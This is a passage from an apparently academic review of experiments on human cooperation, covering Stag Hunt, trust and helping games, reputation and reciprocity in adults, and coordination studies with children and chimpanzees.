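Before the Trade-Off Game, the 436 participants, all Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played a single Stag Hunt. Each player earned 40 cents if both hunted stag, 25 cents for hunting hare, and 5 cents for hunting stag alone. The threshold belief was therefore 0.57, meaning that hunting stag had the higher expected payoff only if the other player's chance of hunting stag was above 57%.

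Capraro and colleagues preregistered two rival predictions. If a preference for efficiency drives stag hunting, people who choose the efficient division should hunt stag more often. If morality drives it, people who choose the option labelled as moral should hunt stag more often. The two predictions are the same when the efficient division is labelled "generous", because it is then also the moral option, so only the "fair" and "unfair" labels can distinguish them.

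| Labels | Division chosen | People | Hunted stag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient is "generous" | efficient | 182 | 60.99% |
| | equal | 38 | 63.16% |
| Equal is "fair" | efficient | 81 | 72.84% |
| | equal | 135 | 59.26% |

Under the "fair" labels, people who chose the efficient division hunted stag nearly 14 percentage points more often than those who chose the equal one. This supports the efficiency prediction, though the difference is only just statistically significant. Under the "generous" labels, people who chose the efficient division hunted stag slightly less often, although both predictions were that they would hunt it more often.

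Capraro and colleagues explain the discrepancy by arguing that someone who picks the efficient division even though it is called "unfair" probably cares a lot about efficiency, while many people who pick it when it is called "generous" may just be following the label. This is plausible, but the registered prediction did not distinguish between the labels. The difference between the two patterns could also be due to chance, because only 38 people chose to be "ungenerous", which makes the comparison under those labels very imprecise.

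The statistical model, which predicts who hunted stag from the division chosen, the labels and the combination of the two, is weak overall. Its likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much these three predictors improve on predicting the same rate for everyone, is 4.63. Predictors unrelated to stag hunting would do at least that well about one time in five. Across both sets of labels, 65 percent of those who chose the efficient division hunted stag, compared with 60 percent of those who chose the equal one, which is weak support for the claim that efficiency is the main motive.

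The evidence against the moral prediction is better. About 60 percent of those who chose the option with the moral label hunted stag, compared with 70 percent of those who rejected it. That gap could also be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the moral prediction implies, and it makes a positive link as strong as the one Capraro and Rand found in the Prisoner's Dilemma unlikely. But the test measures how readily people follow moral labels about dividing money, and a player could ignore those labels and still believe that partners in a joint project should do their part.

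The experiment also did not measure what players expected of their partners. Overall, 63 percent hunted stag, so hunting stag earned an average of 27 cents and hunting hare earned 25. A player who guessed this rate correctly would have hunted stag out of self-interest alone. A pure efficiency preference would lower the threshold for hunting stag from 0.57 to 0.29, but people who prefer efficient outcomes may also assume that others do too, and could hunt stag more often because they are more confident in their partners.

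### Whether people think hunting stag is right

Stag hunting might be unrelated to moral choices because players see nothing moral in it. To check, Capraro and colleagues gave 87 other people the same instructions and asked what the morally right choice was. Fifty-three (61 percent) said hunting stag. In Capraro and Rand's earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 129 of 160 people (81 percent) said cooperating.

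The 61 percent who answered that hunting stag is right may overstate how many people hold a moral view about the Stag Hunt, because people without one still have to answer. Suppose nobody thinks hunting hare is right and people with no opinion pick at random. Then only about 22 percent really believe hunting stag is right, and the other 39 points come from guesses. On the same assumptions, about 61 percent really believe cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is right.

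The comparison is limited because the two groups took part in separate studies and may have differed in more than the game they read about. Also, different people judged the Stag Hunt and played it, so the data do not establish whether those who think hunting stag is right hunt it more often.

Moral judgments seem to affect behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* (2020) cites an experiment in which people behaved more prosocially in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the dictator game after researchers asked them what they personally thought was right. The same question should have less effect in the Stag Hunt if fewer people have a firm moral view about that game to be reminded of.

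Capraro and colleagues suggest that people see less morality in hunting stag because it costs nothing when the partner joins in. On this proposal, people judge an act's morality less by its benefit to the group than by its cost to the person who does it. They add that cost cannot be the only factor, since neither option in the Trade-Off Game costs the chooser anything, yet the labels change which one people consider moral.

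Hunting stag can cost a player money, though. With these payoffs, a player who thinks her partner is only 40 percent likely to join her gives up an average of 6 cents by hunting stag. If cost made an act moral, her choice should seem more admirable as her partner becomes less likely to join her. But her sacrifice is also more likely to be wasted, and people may see little merit in a sacrifice that helps nobody.

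The difference in judgments could also come from what cooperation does for the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating helps even a partner who defects, and a defector gains at a cooperator's expense. Neither is true in the Stag Hunt. What a cooperator gives up, what the partner gains, and whether a defector can exploit a cooperator all differ between the two games, so comparing them cannot show which difference people were responding to.

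### What people would punish in the trust game

Researchers have studied moral norms in the trust game by asking what people would punish. In *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, Bicchieri, Xiao and Muldoon (2011) asked participants how much they would reduce the payoff of an investor who does not trust or a trustee who does not repay trust. Participants also predicted the most common answer. The survey offered rewards to encourage careful responses.

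In a survey by Bicchieri and colleagues, most participants believed that most people would punish a trustee who failed to repay an investor's trust, but they did not expect most people to punish an investor who withheld trust. This held whether the players were strangers or friends. The researchers concluded that there is a social norm of returning money but found no evidence of one for sending it. Reiersen (2018), in *Drivers of trust and trustworthiness*, used the same survey and reached much the same conclusion.

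People also feel wronged when a trustee returns too little, even if he never promised anything. In *Trust and Cheating*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2012) asked players in a trust game what they would count as cheating. The vast majority of investors said they would feel cheated if they got back less than they had sent.

One reason to treat the players differently is that the investor is free to stay out. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, study a norm under which nobody has to enter an interaction, but people who voluntarily do so must then behave as others commonly expect. Rousseau's hunter, who leaves his post after joining the hunt, would break this norm. It is less clear that players in the laboratory Stag Hunt have entered an interaction when they make their choices, because they choose simultaneously and have agreed to nothing.

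If Bicchieri and colleagues are right, investors can trust without feeling a duty to. Reiersen suggests that they send money because they know trustees feel bound to return it. Cooperation would then depend on both trust and a moral norm, because investors would be trusting trustees to follow the norm.

### Trusting a stranger out of respect

This explanation requires investors to expect money back. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer (2025) argue that many people trust strangers without thinking repayment likely enough to justify the risk. In their usual game, the investor can keep $5 or send it. If she sends it, it becomes $20, and the trustee either returns $10 or keeps everything. A selfish investor who doesn't mind risk should send the money if she thinks she has at least a 50 percent chance of getting $10 back.

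In two studies published in 2009, Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked people how likely the trustee was to return money and what chance of winning they would need before betting $5 on a lottery to get $10. Dunning and colleagues calculate how many participants should have trusted if they had treated the trustee like a lottery.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average expected chance of a return | 45% | 59% |
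| Average chance required in a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Should have trusted, given their own answers | 30% | 30% |
| Did trust | 64% | 56% |
| Trustees who returned money | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many people trusted as their own answers would justify. Dunning and colleagues attribute this excess to a norm of respect. Keeping the $5 suggests the trustee is dishonest, and people feel they should not insult a stranger. Dunning and his co-authors had proposed this explanation in a 2014 paper, *Trust at zero acquaintance*.

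A further experiment removed the possible insult by making some trustees flip a coin to determine whether they returned the money, while others decided for themselves. Refusing to rely on a coin implies nothing about the trustee's character. The coin slightly improved the investor's odds, yet only 44 percent of investors sent money when it would decide, compared with 67 percent when the trustee would. Participants also thought it less rude for an investor to keep the $5 when a coin would decide, and this difference statistically accounted for the drop in trust.

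Dunning and colleagues also presented the same payoffs in two ways. If the first player declined to take a risk, each player got $5. If she took the risk, the second player could either give them each $10 or take $15 and leave her with nothing. In one version, students read a description of a trust game in which one player moved after the other. In the other, they saw the payoffs in a table, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players chose at once. Across two studies, 218 students played both versions.

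In the trust version, 63 percent took the risk in the first study and 56 percent in the second, compared with 31 and 36 percent in the table version. The students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust version, but this explained only part of the difference. Other people who read the instructions compared the table to chess, poker and roulette, and the trust game to doing a favour or helping a colleague.

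Dunning and colleagues acknowledge that the table version was not a true Prisoner's Dilemma, since the first player could gain by cooperating with a cooperative partner. Her payoffs have the same structure as in a Stag Hunt. Presentation can therefore change how many people take a risk on a partner even when the payoffs stay the same. However, the versions also differed in whether the second player knew that the first had trusted him. Students might reasonably have expected him to be more considerate if he knew, and their stated expectations suggest that they did.

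### What the investor feels she should do

On the respect account, people trust because they feel they should, not because they enjoy being kind. In the 2014 research, 41 percent of those who trusted said they did not want to or were ambivalent about it, but only 18 percent said they should not or were ambivalent about whether they should. People also expected to feel more tense and guilty if they kept the money than if they sent it. This difference in feelings explained 13 percent of the variation in who trusted. Expectations explained 9 percent, the pleasant feelings that often go with altruism 6 percent, and willingness to take risks 0.3 percent.

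These figures do not show that guilt matters much more than expectations. The gap between 13 and 9 percent is small, and asking people how it would feel to refuse is very close to asking whether they will refuse. Ashraf et al. found a much larger role for expectations, but their investors could send any part of a larger sum, so they could send a little to be polite to the trustee and decide how much more to send based on their expectations.

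Altruism is a less likely explanation for the excess trust. Dunning and colleagues report that people were no more willing to bet on a coin when a win would also pay another person. Giving the trustee $5 to start with, so that he was no poorer than the investor, did not reduce trust either.

The weakest part of the case is its reliance on stated expectations. Between 79 and 90 percent of trustees returned money, so investors' behavior fit the true rate better than it fit their own estimates. People may give a cynical estimate on a questionnaire and still feel fairly confident about the person they are dealing with. If so, much of the "excess" trust would be ordinary trust that the questionnaire did not measure. The same confidence could explain part of the drop when a coin replaced the trustee, but it would not explain why people thought it ruder to refuse a person than a coin.

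Dunning and colleagues acknowledge that people trust more when researchers raise their expectations of a return, and that these people earn more as a result.

Dunning and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Bohnet and Zeckhauser, whose investors asked for better odds from a person than from a lottery. Part of the reason may be that Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked investors for a minimum acceptable probability, so nobody had to turn down a particular partner. In the $5 game, an investor says yes or no to one person, and a refusal can feel like an accusation. The break-even chance was also higher in the $5 game. Dunning and colleagues found that people expected to feel betrayed if the trustee kept the money, but how betrayed they expected to feel did not predict whether they trusted.

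### The objection from exploitation

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, reject the idea that trusting could be a general social norm. They argue that if everyone had to trust, dishonest people could easily exploit them. They add that if trusting were a norm, third parties would punish people who failed to trust, and they cite the survey by Bicchieri and colleagues as evidence that third parties do not.

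The argument about exploitation works against a duty to trust everybody in all circumstances, but Dunning and colleagues describe a narrower duty not to question a stranger's honesty without a reason. People who follow it could still refuse someone who had cheated before. Following it was also profitable in the 2009 studies. At the return rates in the table above, an investor who always sent the $5 would have earned an average of $7.90 in the first study and $9 in the second. But investors lost money on average in Berg and colleagues' original experiment, so a duty to trust can also be costly.

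Krueger and colleagues accept a weaker claim, that people who entrust more to a partner are seen as more moral. They leave open whether a norm leads anyone to trust too much once other influences are accounted for. For example, investors may imagine what they would do as trustees and assume that others would do the same. Another influence is that people who trust learn how honest others are, while suspicious people never find out that they were wrong. This could explain why so many people underestimate trustees.

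### A duty that nobody enforces

Both sides could be right about their own data. Bicchieri and colleagues asked what other people would punish, while Dunning and colleagues asked investors what they felt they should do. People may consider it rude to distrust a stranger without thinking it should be punished.

Macko and Malawski (2021), in *Is trusting a norm?*, tested whether people punish distrust when they can do so at less cost, by avoiding those who show it. They again found that people were unwilling to fine an investor for sending nothing. But the 116 participants were more willing to choose someone who had sent money as a partner for a later task than someone who had not. In a second study, 270 people each chose between a stranger with no record and an investor who had sent nothing, a small amount or a moderate amount. Only men who understood the game well preferred the stranger to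 the investor who had sent nothing.

This is weak evidence of moral disapproval, partly because people have a practical reason to avoid such investors. An investor who sends money is a more profitable partner, so someone who sees nothing wrong with distrust might still prefer her.

Whether an unenforced duty counts as a norm depends partly on the definition. Under Bicchieri's definition, others may punish people who break a social norm but need not, so a social norm can exist without fines. Psychologists also speak of personal norms, which people follow because of their own standards. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that others may approve or disapprove of a personal norm, but this is not what drives people to follow it. An investor who feels guilty about insulting a stranger could be following a personal norm even if nobody would blame her for keeping her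 money.

Personal norms may matter more than Bicchieri's account suggests. The same 2022 paper cites an experiment in which personal norms predicted cooperation better than social norms did in a public-goods game, where people pay into a shared fund. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) argues that personal norms also help to explain cooperation and trustworthiness between strangers who meet only once. It acknowledges that personal norms may come from social norms, since people can adopt a group's rules and then follow them to protect their self-image.

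If a norm counts as moral only when people disapprove of those who break it, returning money is clearly a moral norm, and sending it is a borderline case. Investors say they should send money, and observers think better of those who do, but there is little sign that observers condemn those who don't. Praise for trusting investors does not show that trust is a duty, because people also admire acts that nobody is obliged to perform, such as large gifts to charity.

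A felt duty can affect choices whether or not anyone else enforces it, and in the $5 game even a weak one could be enough. In the first 2009 study, the average investor expected a 45 percent chance of a return but required a 62 percent chance before she would choose a lottery. With $10 to win, that 17-point gap would be closed if not seeming insulting were worth about $1.70 to her. In the second study, $1.60 would be enough. If the stakes were ten times higher and the wish not to seem insulting stayed the same, it would make up less than two of the 17 points. However, people may feel that refusing to trust someone with more money is a bigger insult.

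The respect account should apply less strongly to the Stag Hunt than to trust games. A player who keeps the money instead of sending it to the trustee suggests that the trustee might be a cheat, whereas a player who hunts hare suggests only that the partner might be cautious. That is much less insulting, so players have less reason to feel guilty about hunting hare.

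## Adults when reputation is switched on and off

Experimenters can study whether players cooperate out of duty or concern for their reputation by controlling who sees their past choices, since of these two motives, only duty should still lead them to cooperate when those choices are hidden. Most of this research uses a simpler game than the Stag Hunt or the trust game.

### The helping game

The helping game is the laboratory version of the donation game, in which a donor can pay to give a recipient a larger amount. The recipient makes no choice and so cannot return the favour. Partners and roles change from round to round, and the donor usually sees how often the recipient has helped others.

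Seinen and Schram found that donors helped recipients with good records more often. But helping a generous recipient also improved the donor's own record, so donors may have wanted to reward the recipient or only to look good to the next donor.

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated these motives by giving only half the players a public record at any time. Eighty students in Zurich played in groups of 16 for 80 rounds. In each round, a computer paired them at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could give up 6 points so that the other received 15 points. A public record showed how often a player had helped in her last five turns as donor. Each player had a public record for either the first 40 rounds or the last 40, and everyone knew this from the start. Donors without a public record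 could still see the public records of recipients, but later donors would not see what they had done.

| | Recipient's record is public | Recipient's record is private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor's record is public | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| Donor's record is private | 37% helped | 32% helped |

Donors helped about twice as often when their own record was public. Twenty of the 80 students never helped while their record was private but helped several times while it was public. Only 16 did not generally help more when their record was public.

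Players also seem to have worked out how good a record they needed. Given how donors responded to records, the most profitable one was four acts of help out of five. It earned an average of 2.4 points per round, compared with 1.9 for a perfect record and nothing for a record of never helping. Four out of five was the most common public record, while the most common private record was zero. Players with public records helped more when their record was below four and less when it was above four.

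In the 2004 version of their paper, Engelmann and Fischbacher also mention that some people may help in public to set an example of what they think is right. That would make part of the difference between public and private donors moral. However, someone setting an example has no reason to help less once her record passes four. Public donors helped 74 percent of the time over the first 40 rounds but only 29 percent in the 40th, just before the experimenters cleared the records. This late drop is less informative, because a donor's last choice could neither improve her reputation nor set an example for later donors.

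### Helping when reputation is switched off

Donors helped 32 percent of the time when they had no reputation to build and knew nothing about the recipient (bottom right of the table). Altruism, a preference for efficiency or an unconditional norm could explain this. Helping took 6 points from the donor and gave the recipient 15, so an altruist who values a stranger's points at 0.4 of her own would break even. Some donors may also have wanted to impress the experimenters, who could see every choice and whose instructions used the word "help".

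In all five sessions, donors with private records also helped more often when the recipient had a better public record. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this pure indirect reciprocity, because these donors rewarded helpful people without improving their own reputation. Concern for the total payoff cannot explain it, since helping adds 9 points whatever the recipient had done. A dislike of inequality cannot explain it either. Players with better records generally earned more, up to a record of four, so a donor who wanted to reduce inequality would have favoured players with worse records.

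Engelmann and Fischbacher think a model by the economist David Levine fits their results best. In this model, people care more about others who seem altruistic. For example, a donor might value the points of someone who rarely helps at 0.3 of her own and those of someone who often helps at 0.5, and so help only the second. But a donor who follows the conditional norm "help those who help others" would make the same choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether she likes helpful people or thinks they deserve help.

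Donors with public records gave less weight to the recipient's record, probably because refusing an unhelpful person damaged their own. The record showed how often they had refused but not why. This is the scoring dilemma from the theory of indirect reciprocity. Players who were strongly influenced by having a public record, but did not favour helpful recipients, earned 1.23 times their session's average. Those who favoured helpful recipients and were little influenced by having a public record earned 0.69 times the average. Most of this gap came from how players managed their own reputations. Whether they favoured helpful recipients made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

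### Whether people excuse a justified refusal

One remedy for the scoring dilemma is to show whom a person refused to help. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, tested whether people use this information. Their 168 participants in Göttingen met a new partner in each of 11 rounds and could give up 5 or 10 points, depending on their group, to give the partner 25. From the third round on, they usually learned whether the partner had helped in the previous round, and whether the person the partner met in that round had helped in the round before it.

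In rounds 5 and 11, participants instead said what they would do for each of the four possible histories, so the experimenters could see each participant's complete rule. The table shows how many people used each rule in round 11, with 84 participants at each cost.

| Rule | Cost of 5 | Cost of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help everyone | 23 | 25 |
| Help only those who helped last time | 21 | 25 |
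| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 11 | 5 |
| Refuse only those who refused a non-helper | 13 | 6 |
| Help no one | 6 | 12 |
| Other rules | 10 | 11 |

The third rule matches simple standing, under which a person may refuse to help someone who has behaved badly. Only 16 of the 168 participants used it, and 19 used the opposite rule. On average, participants were about as willing to help someone whose refusal was justified as someone whose refusal was not. At the lower cost of helping, 42 percent would have helped after a justified refusal and 43 percent after an unjustified one. At the higher cost, the figures were 38 and 44 percent.

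Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless see strong support for their evolutionary model, which predicts that people will use a mixture of the first four rules. These rules accounted for 77 percent of participants. But people following any of the four rules help anyone who helped last time, and the four rules together cover every possible way of treating people who refused. The prediction therefore succeeded mainly because most participants helped those who had helped, which a much simpler theory would also predict.

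Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. According to Engelmann and Fischbacher's 2004 review, Bolton and colleagues found that cooperation rose when donors learned about the recipient's previous partner, and that donors' choices were consistent with a standing rule. Milinski and colleagues found behaviour closer to image scoring, which counts every refusal against a person, whatever the reason. Keeping track of who deserved what is hard in a laboratory, where people know each other only by numbers or invented names. Participants who ignored the reason for a refusal may have found it too complicated to use rather than morally irrelevant.

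The rules in the table are not pure moral judgments either. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that a player may help because she approves of what her partner did or because she is thinking about how others will treat her. Participants knew that their next partner would normally learn what they had done, so someone who helped everyone could have been an altruist or just careful about her reputation.

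### Showing a trustee's past

In the trust game, a record can also help an investor predict whether she will get her money back. *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011) compared two kinds of record. The investor could keep 35 points or send them to the trustee, who then received 100 and either kept everything or returned 45. An investor who cared only about her average earnings would send the points only if she thought the chance of a return was at least 78 percent (35/45).

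The participants were 160 students in Shanghai, who played 36 rounds in groups of ten with random partners. Each spent half the rounds as investor and half as trustee. In one version, investors had no information about the trustee. In another, they could look up how often the trustee had returned money in that role, and in the third, how often the trustee had sent money as an investor.

| Information available to the investor | Investors who sent money | Trustees who returned money |
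| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 24% |
| How often the trustee had returned money | 54% | 66% |
| How often the trustee had sent money | 54% | 28% |

A trustee's record of returning money can help an investor predict what he will do next, even if she has no wish to reward anyone. His record of sending money is a less direct guide, because it describes his behaviour as an investor. If investors still favour trustees who have sent money, they may be rewarding trust as good conduct. Such a preference is relevant to the dispute over whether trusting is a norm, because investors here can penalise distrust by keeping their money, without paying to impose a fine.

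Investors favoured people with a history of trusting. They sent money to 78 percent of trustees whose record showed that they had themselves sent money more than nine times out of ten, but to only 23 percent of those who had sent it at most four times out of ten. Investors sent money even though doing so lost them money in the short run. Because 28 percent of trustees returned 45 points, an investor got back an average of about 13 points for the 35 she gave up.

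In the first half of the experiment, people who sent money more often also returned it more often, so a person's record of sending could help predict whether they would return money. In the second half, this relationship was no longer clear, but investors continued to rely on the record. Charness and colleagues conclude that investors initially used past trust partly to predict trustworthiness, and that indirect reciprocity gradually replaced this motive. Investors may not have realised that the record had become a poor forecast, although they could have noticed from their own losses.

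Unlike the private donors in Zurich, these investors were also building their own records, which could be profitable. Sending money every time instead of never cost about 22 points per turn as investor. At the rates above, having an excellent record instead of a poor one raised the chance of receiving money as trustee by 55 percentage points, worth 55 points per turn to someone who kept everything. People who sent money more often earned more overall, though the relationship was not clear when Charness and colleagues compared people within the same group.

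A wish for a good record explains why an investor would send money, but not why she would prefer trustees with good records, since sending money to anyone improved her record equally. Charness and colleagues suggest that investors with good records could occasionally refuse to send money without doing their records much harm. If they also cared somewhat about the total payoff, they might have refused only people who rarely sent money, to encourage everyone to send more.

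The investors may have been rewarding generosity. It is doubtful that they were rewarding trust, in the sense of relying on another person to cooperate, because so few trustees returned anything that sending 35 points was close to making a gift. Charness and colleagues point out that the game would be equivalent to the helping game if no trustee ever returned money.

People widely disapprove of trustees who keep everything, yet about three quarters of trustees did so when investors could not look up their record of returning money. When investors could see this record, about two thirds of trustees returned money. Returning money left a trustee with 55 points instead of 100. A norm that most people would endorse can thus have a modest effect on what they do when breaking it is profitable and later partners will not hear of it.

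### Passing kindness on

Upstream reciprocity, in which people who have received help go on to help someone else, requires no record of past behavior, but it is easy to confuse with other motives. For example, a person who receives a gift is also richer and may share more for that reason alone.

Chuan and Zhang (2025), in *Pay it forward*, designed three games that avoid this problem. Each game has three players and uses chips worth $1 each. A chip becomes two when one player gives it to the next. In the control game, the first player has two chips and makes no choice, the second has three, and the third has none. The second player can keep all three chips or give one, which leaves everybody with two.

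In the other two games, the first person starts with three chips and the second with one. If the first gives a chip to the second, they hold two and three, as in the control game. The second person then faces the same choice with the same payoffs, except that the first person has just been kind to her.

| What happened before the second person's choice | Second person gave |
| --- | --- |
| The first person had no choice (control) | 44.7% |
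| The first person gave, and the second could not have given otherwise | 53.1% |
| The first person gave, and the second could have given anyway | 54.1% |
| The first person kept the chip | 23.3% |

Receiving a gift therefore raised giving by eight or nine percentage points. The much lower rate in the last row is harder to interpret, because the second person then had only one chip, and giving it away would have left her with nothing.

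The first person was no more likely to give when doing so could start a chain. In the two games where the second person could pass the kindness on, 40 and 39 percent gave, compared with 45 percent in the control game. Chuan and Zhang attribute this to a dislike of inequality. In those two games, a first person who gives a chip ends up with less than the second if the second keeps everything, whereas giving in the control game makes everyone equal.

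Chuan and Zhang compared motives by checking how many participants' choices fitted models with different combinations of altruism, indirect reciprocity and a dislike of inequality. The model with all three fitted 90 percent of participants. This fell to 88 percent without a dislike of inequality, 70 percent without reciprocity and 30 percent without altruism. Altruism was therefore the most important motive for giving in general, but it cannot explain why people gave more after receiving a gift than in the control game.

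A conditional norm could explain this as well as a wish to repay kindness could. Someone who thinks people should give if others do would be more likely to give after seeing the first person give, even if she felt no gratitude. Separating the two explanations would require her to see a gift that benefited someone else. *The broken chain* reports evidence against the idea that emotions drive upstream reciprocity, which is another reason not to assume gratitude is responsible.

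The Zurich helping game gives some support to upstream reciprocity. Engelmann and Fischbacher compared donors with the same record of helping, because generous people might both receive and give more help. Among donors who had privately helped in two of their last five turns, 61 percent helped again if they had received help in the previous round, compared with 34 percent of those who had been refused. Donors who had received help were more likely to give it at every level of the private record, but the effect was not very consistent across sessions.

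In *Decomposing indirect reciprocity*, Drucker and colleagues (2023) registered a larger test based on Cox's three trust games, with 450 people in groups of three. In the main game, the first player can send money to the second, and the second can send money to the third. The experimenters triple each transfer. Two control games, modeled on Cox's, test whether first players count on the second player to be generous and whether second players respond to the first player's kindness.

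The registry entry lists no results. Drucker, Horn and colleagues mention only the two-player games in the summary of their 2026 replication of Cox's experiment. Chuan and Zhang made similar comparisons in games with single chips. They found that having received kindness had an effect, but saw no sign that first players gave more because others might pass the kindness on.

### Approval and prediction

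A person who rewards a helper may approve of what he did, or may expect to benefit from dealing with someone helpful. The helping game largely rules out the second explanation for donors with private records, because the recipient makes no choice in that round and cannot recognise the donor later. A donor might still hope that helping the recipient would encourage him to help others, including her. Engelmann and Fischbacher doubt that this matters much, because the motive should weaken as the experiment nears its end, yet these donors' helping did not steadily decline.

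An older experiment comes closer to isolating approval. As Charness and colleagues describe it, Kahneman and colleagues (1986) first had people choose between splitting $20 evenly with a stranger and taking $18 for themselves. Another participant then chose between splitting $12 evenly with someone who had been greedy and splitting $10 evenly with someone who had been fair. Many chose the fair person, even though this cost them $1 and reduced the total payoff, so neither self-interest nor a preference for efficiency explains the choice. They may have wanted to reward fairness, punish greed, or both.

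People also reward kindness to outsiders. Milinski and colleagues found that players in a helping game were more likely to help people who had given to UNICEF. The players seem to have been approving of a good act, although giving to charity may also make the giver seem more likeable.

None of these experiments uses a Stag Hunt, where the effect of a partner's record would be harder to interpret. In the 15/10/0 game, a selfish player would use the record to judge whether her partner was at least two thirds likely to hunt stag. If he had often hunted hare before, she might hunt hare only to protect her 10. Her choice would suggest disapproval if she thought he was 80 percent likely to hunt stag this time but refused to join him because of how he had treated others, since hunting hare would then earn her 2 less on average.

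## Children and chimpanzees in the Stag Hunt

Researchers who study four-year-olds or chimpanzees in the Stag Hunt usually build the payoffs into equipment, so that a player who goes for the large prize alone can see it drop out of reach. They do this because four-year-olds can't read a payoff table and chimpanzees can't follow instructions.

### A Stag Hunt made of tubes and stickers

In *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game* (2012), Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello sat a child and an adult at the low end of three sloping tubes. Each player had their own narrow tube, and they shared a wide one in the middle. An experimenter dropped prizes in at the top, which fell through a hole near the bottom of each tube unless somebody plugged it.

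Each player had one wooden disc. The child could plug the hole in her own tube to catch a plain sticker, which was the hare. The hole in the middle tube was larger and needed both discs. If both players plugged it, each got a nicer sticker and a coloured ball, which were the stag. If only one tried, that player got nothing.

The payoffs have the same structure as in the 15/10/0 game, because a plain sticker is worth the same whatever the partner does. But the threshold belief depends on how much a child likes each prize. It is one third for a child who likes the better prize three times as much as the plain sticker, and close to 1 for a child who likes it only slightly more. Wyman and colleagues checked that children preferred the better prize, but did not measure how strongly.

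The children first practised with one adult, who helped them learn that they could get the plain sticker alone but not the better prize. The experimenters then used pre-tests to check that the children understood this and weren't just following a pattern, such as switching tubes every round, and excluded five who failed. For the test, a new adult became the partner, a barrier hid where each player put her disc, and the experimenters discouraged talking by pretending that a teddy bear was asleep. Most rounds offered only plain stickers, but two test rounds also offered the better prizes.

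In one condition, the new partner looked only at the prizes. In the other, she also made eye contact with the child, raised her eyebrows and smiled slightly. In the first test round, 19 of 23 children went for the shared prize after these signals, compared with 11 of 23 without them. In the second, 15 of 19 did so after the signals and 13 of 23 without them, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

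Wyman and colleagues rely mainly on the first round because its outcome could influence the next choice. The partner plugged the middle hole after smiling and her own hole when she had not smiled. All 11 children who went for the shared prize without a smile from the partner therefore got nothing, yet 10 of them tried again in the second round. They may not have realised why they got nothing, or may have wanted the prize enough to accept poor odds. Some may have thought one should always join in. So a child of this age who goes for the stag may not be confident that her partner will too.

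### What the look changes

Wyman and colleagues suggest that the look created shared knowledge. In both conditions the child could see that the adult had noticed the prizes, but only eye contact made it obvious to both that they had both noticed. This matters in a Stag Hunt because each player has to wonder what the other expects her to do. The child may also have taken the look to mean something like "let's get the big one", which would make her think her partner was more likely to join in.

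Two other explanations don't require any change in expectations. A friendly smile may make a child like the adult and want her to have a nice prize, which lowers the threshold as altruism does. Or the child may feel that she and the adult have agreed to play together, and that taking the plain sticker would let her down.

Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter, in *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, tested whether eye contact alone was enough to get children to cooperate. Seventy-two five-year-olds played with a puppet held by an experimenter, who made the eye contact. A small screen left the children unsure whether their partner could see the big prize. The experimenter always met the child's eyes, but in one condition she widened her eyes and raised her eyebrows, while in the other she kept a neutral face and let her gaze drift past the child. After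 the expressive look, 28 of 36 children went for the big prize, compared with 17 of 36 after the neutral one.

This makes it unlikely that eye contact by itself produced the earlier result. The sample was quite selective, though, since another 44 children took part but were excluded. Thirteen of them had told the experimenter what they were going to do, although they were not supposed to communicate.

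The puppet always took the small prize, so children who went for the big one got nothing. These children showed more signs of tension and disappointment, such as frowning or touching their faces, if they had received the expressive look (an average of 3.75 signs, compared with 1.65 otherwise). This suggests they had been more confident that the puppet would cooperate. But only one child in each condition complained that the puppet had done something wrong, so there was little sign that the children thought it had broken a commitment.

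Siposova and colleagues ran a second study to make complaints more likely, with 72 six- and seven-year-olds who each played with an adult partner. The child could sit on a "beach" and win a small picture, or jump into a "lake" and win better stickers if the partner jumped too. Before choosing, the child and partner looked at each other through a tube that showed only the area around the eyes. The partner then stayed on the beach.

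After an expressive look, 47 percent of the children who had jumped complained that the partner should have done what she had indicated, compared with 17 percent after a neutral look. Yet 75 percent in both conditions said they had expected her to jump. The expressive look therefore seems to have made children feel entitled to her cooperation.

Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted a complaint only if the child mentioned something the partner had communicated, and a neutral look gave children less to mention. The training may also have taught children to complain. In several practice rounds, the partner suggested jumping and then stayed on the beach, and if a child did not correct her, the experimenters encouraged the child to do so. Children who said they had expected her to jump could also have been fairly sure in one condition and almost certain in the other.

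The complaints are also about what the partner ought to have done, and the child may have jumped for a different reason. Siposova and colleagues analysed only the children who jumped, leaving out 15 who stayed on the beach. When those children are included, 36 of 43 jumped after the expressive look and 36 of 44 after the neutral one. The look had almost no effect on cooperation in this study, perhaps because most children wanted the better stickers enough to jump anyway.

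If a child jumps because her partner has made a commitment, she is trusting the partner to keep it, much as an investor may rely on a trustee's sense of duty. This study comes closest to separating expectation from obligation in a children's Stag Hunt. But like the other Stag Hunts with children or animals described here, it does not test whether a player's own choice rests on trust or on a norm.

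### Going first and following

Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, compared the two species in a game that Bullinger and colleagues had given to chimpanzees in 2011. In the original, two chimpanzees were each collecting a poor food when a better food appeared that they could get only by working together. The chimpanzees had learned in training that one that tried for the better food alone would lose both foods.

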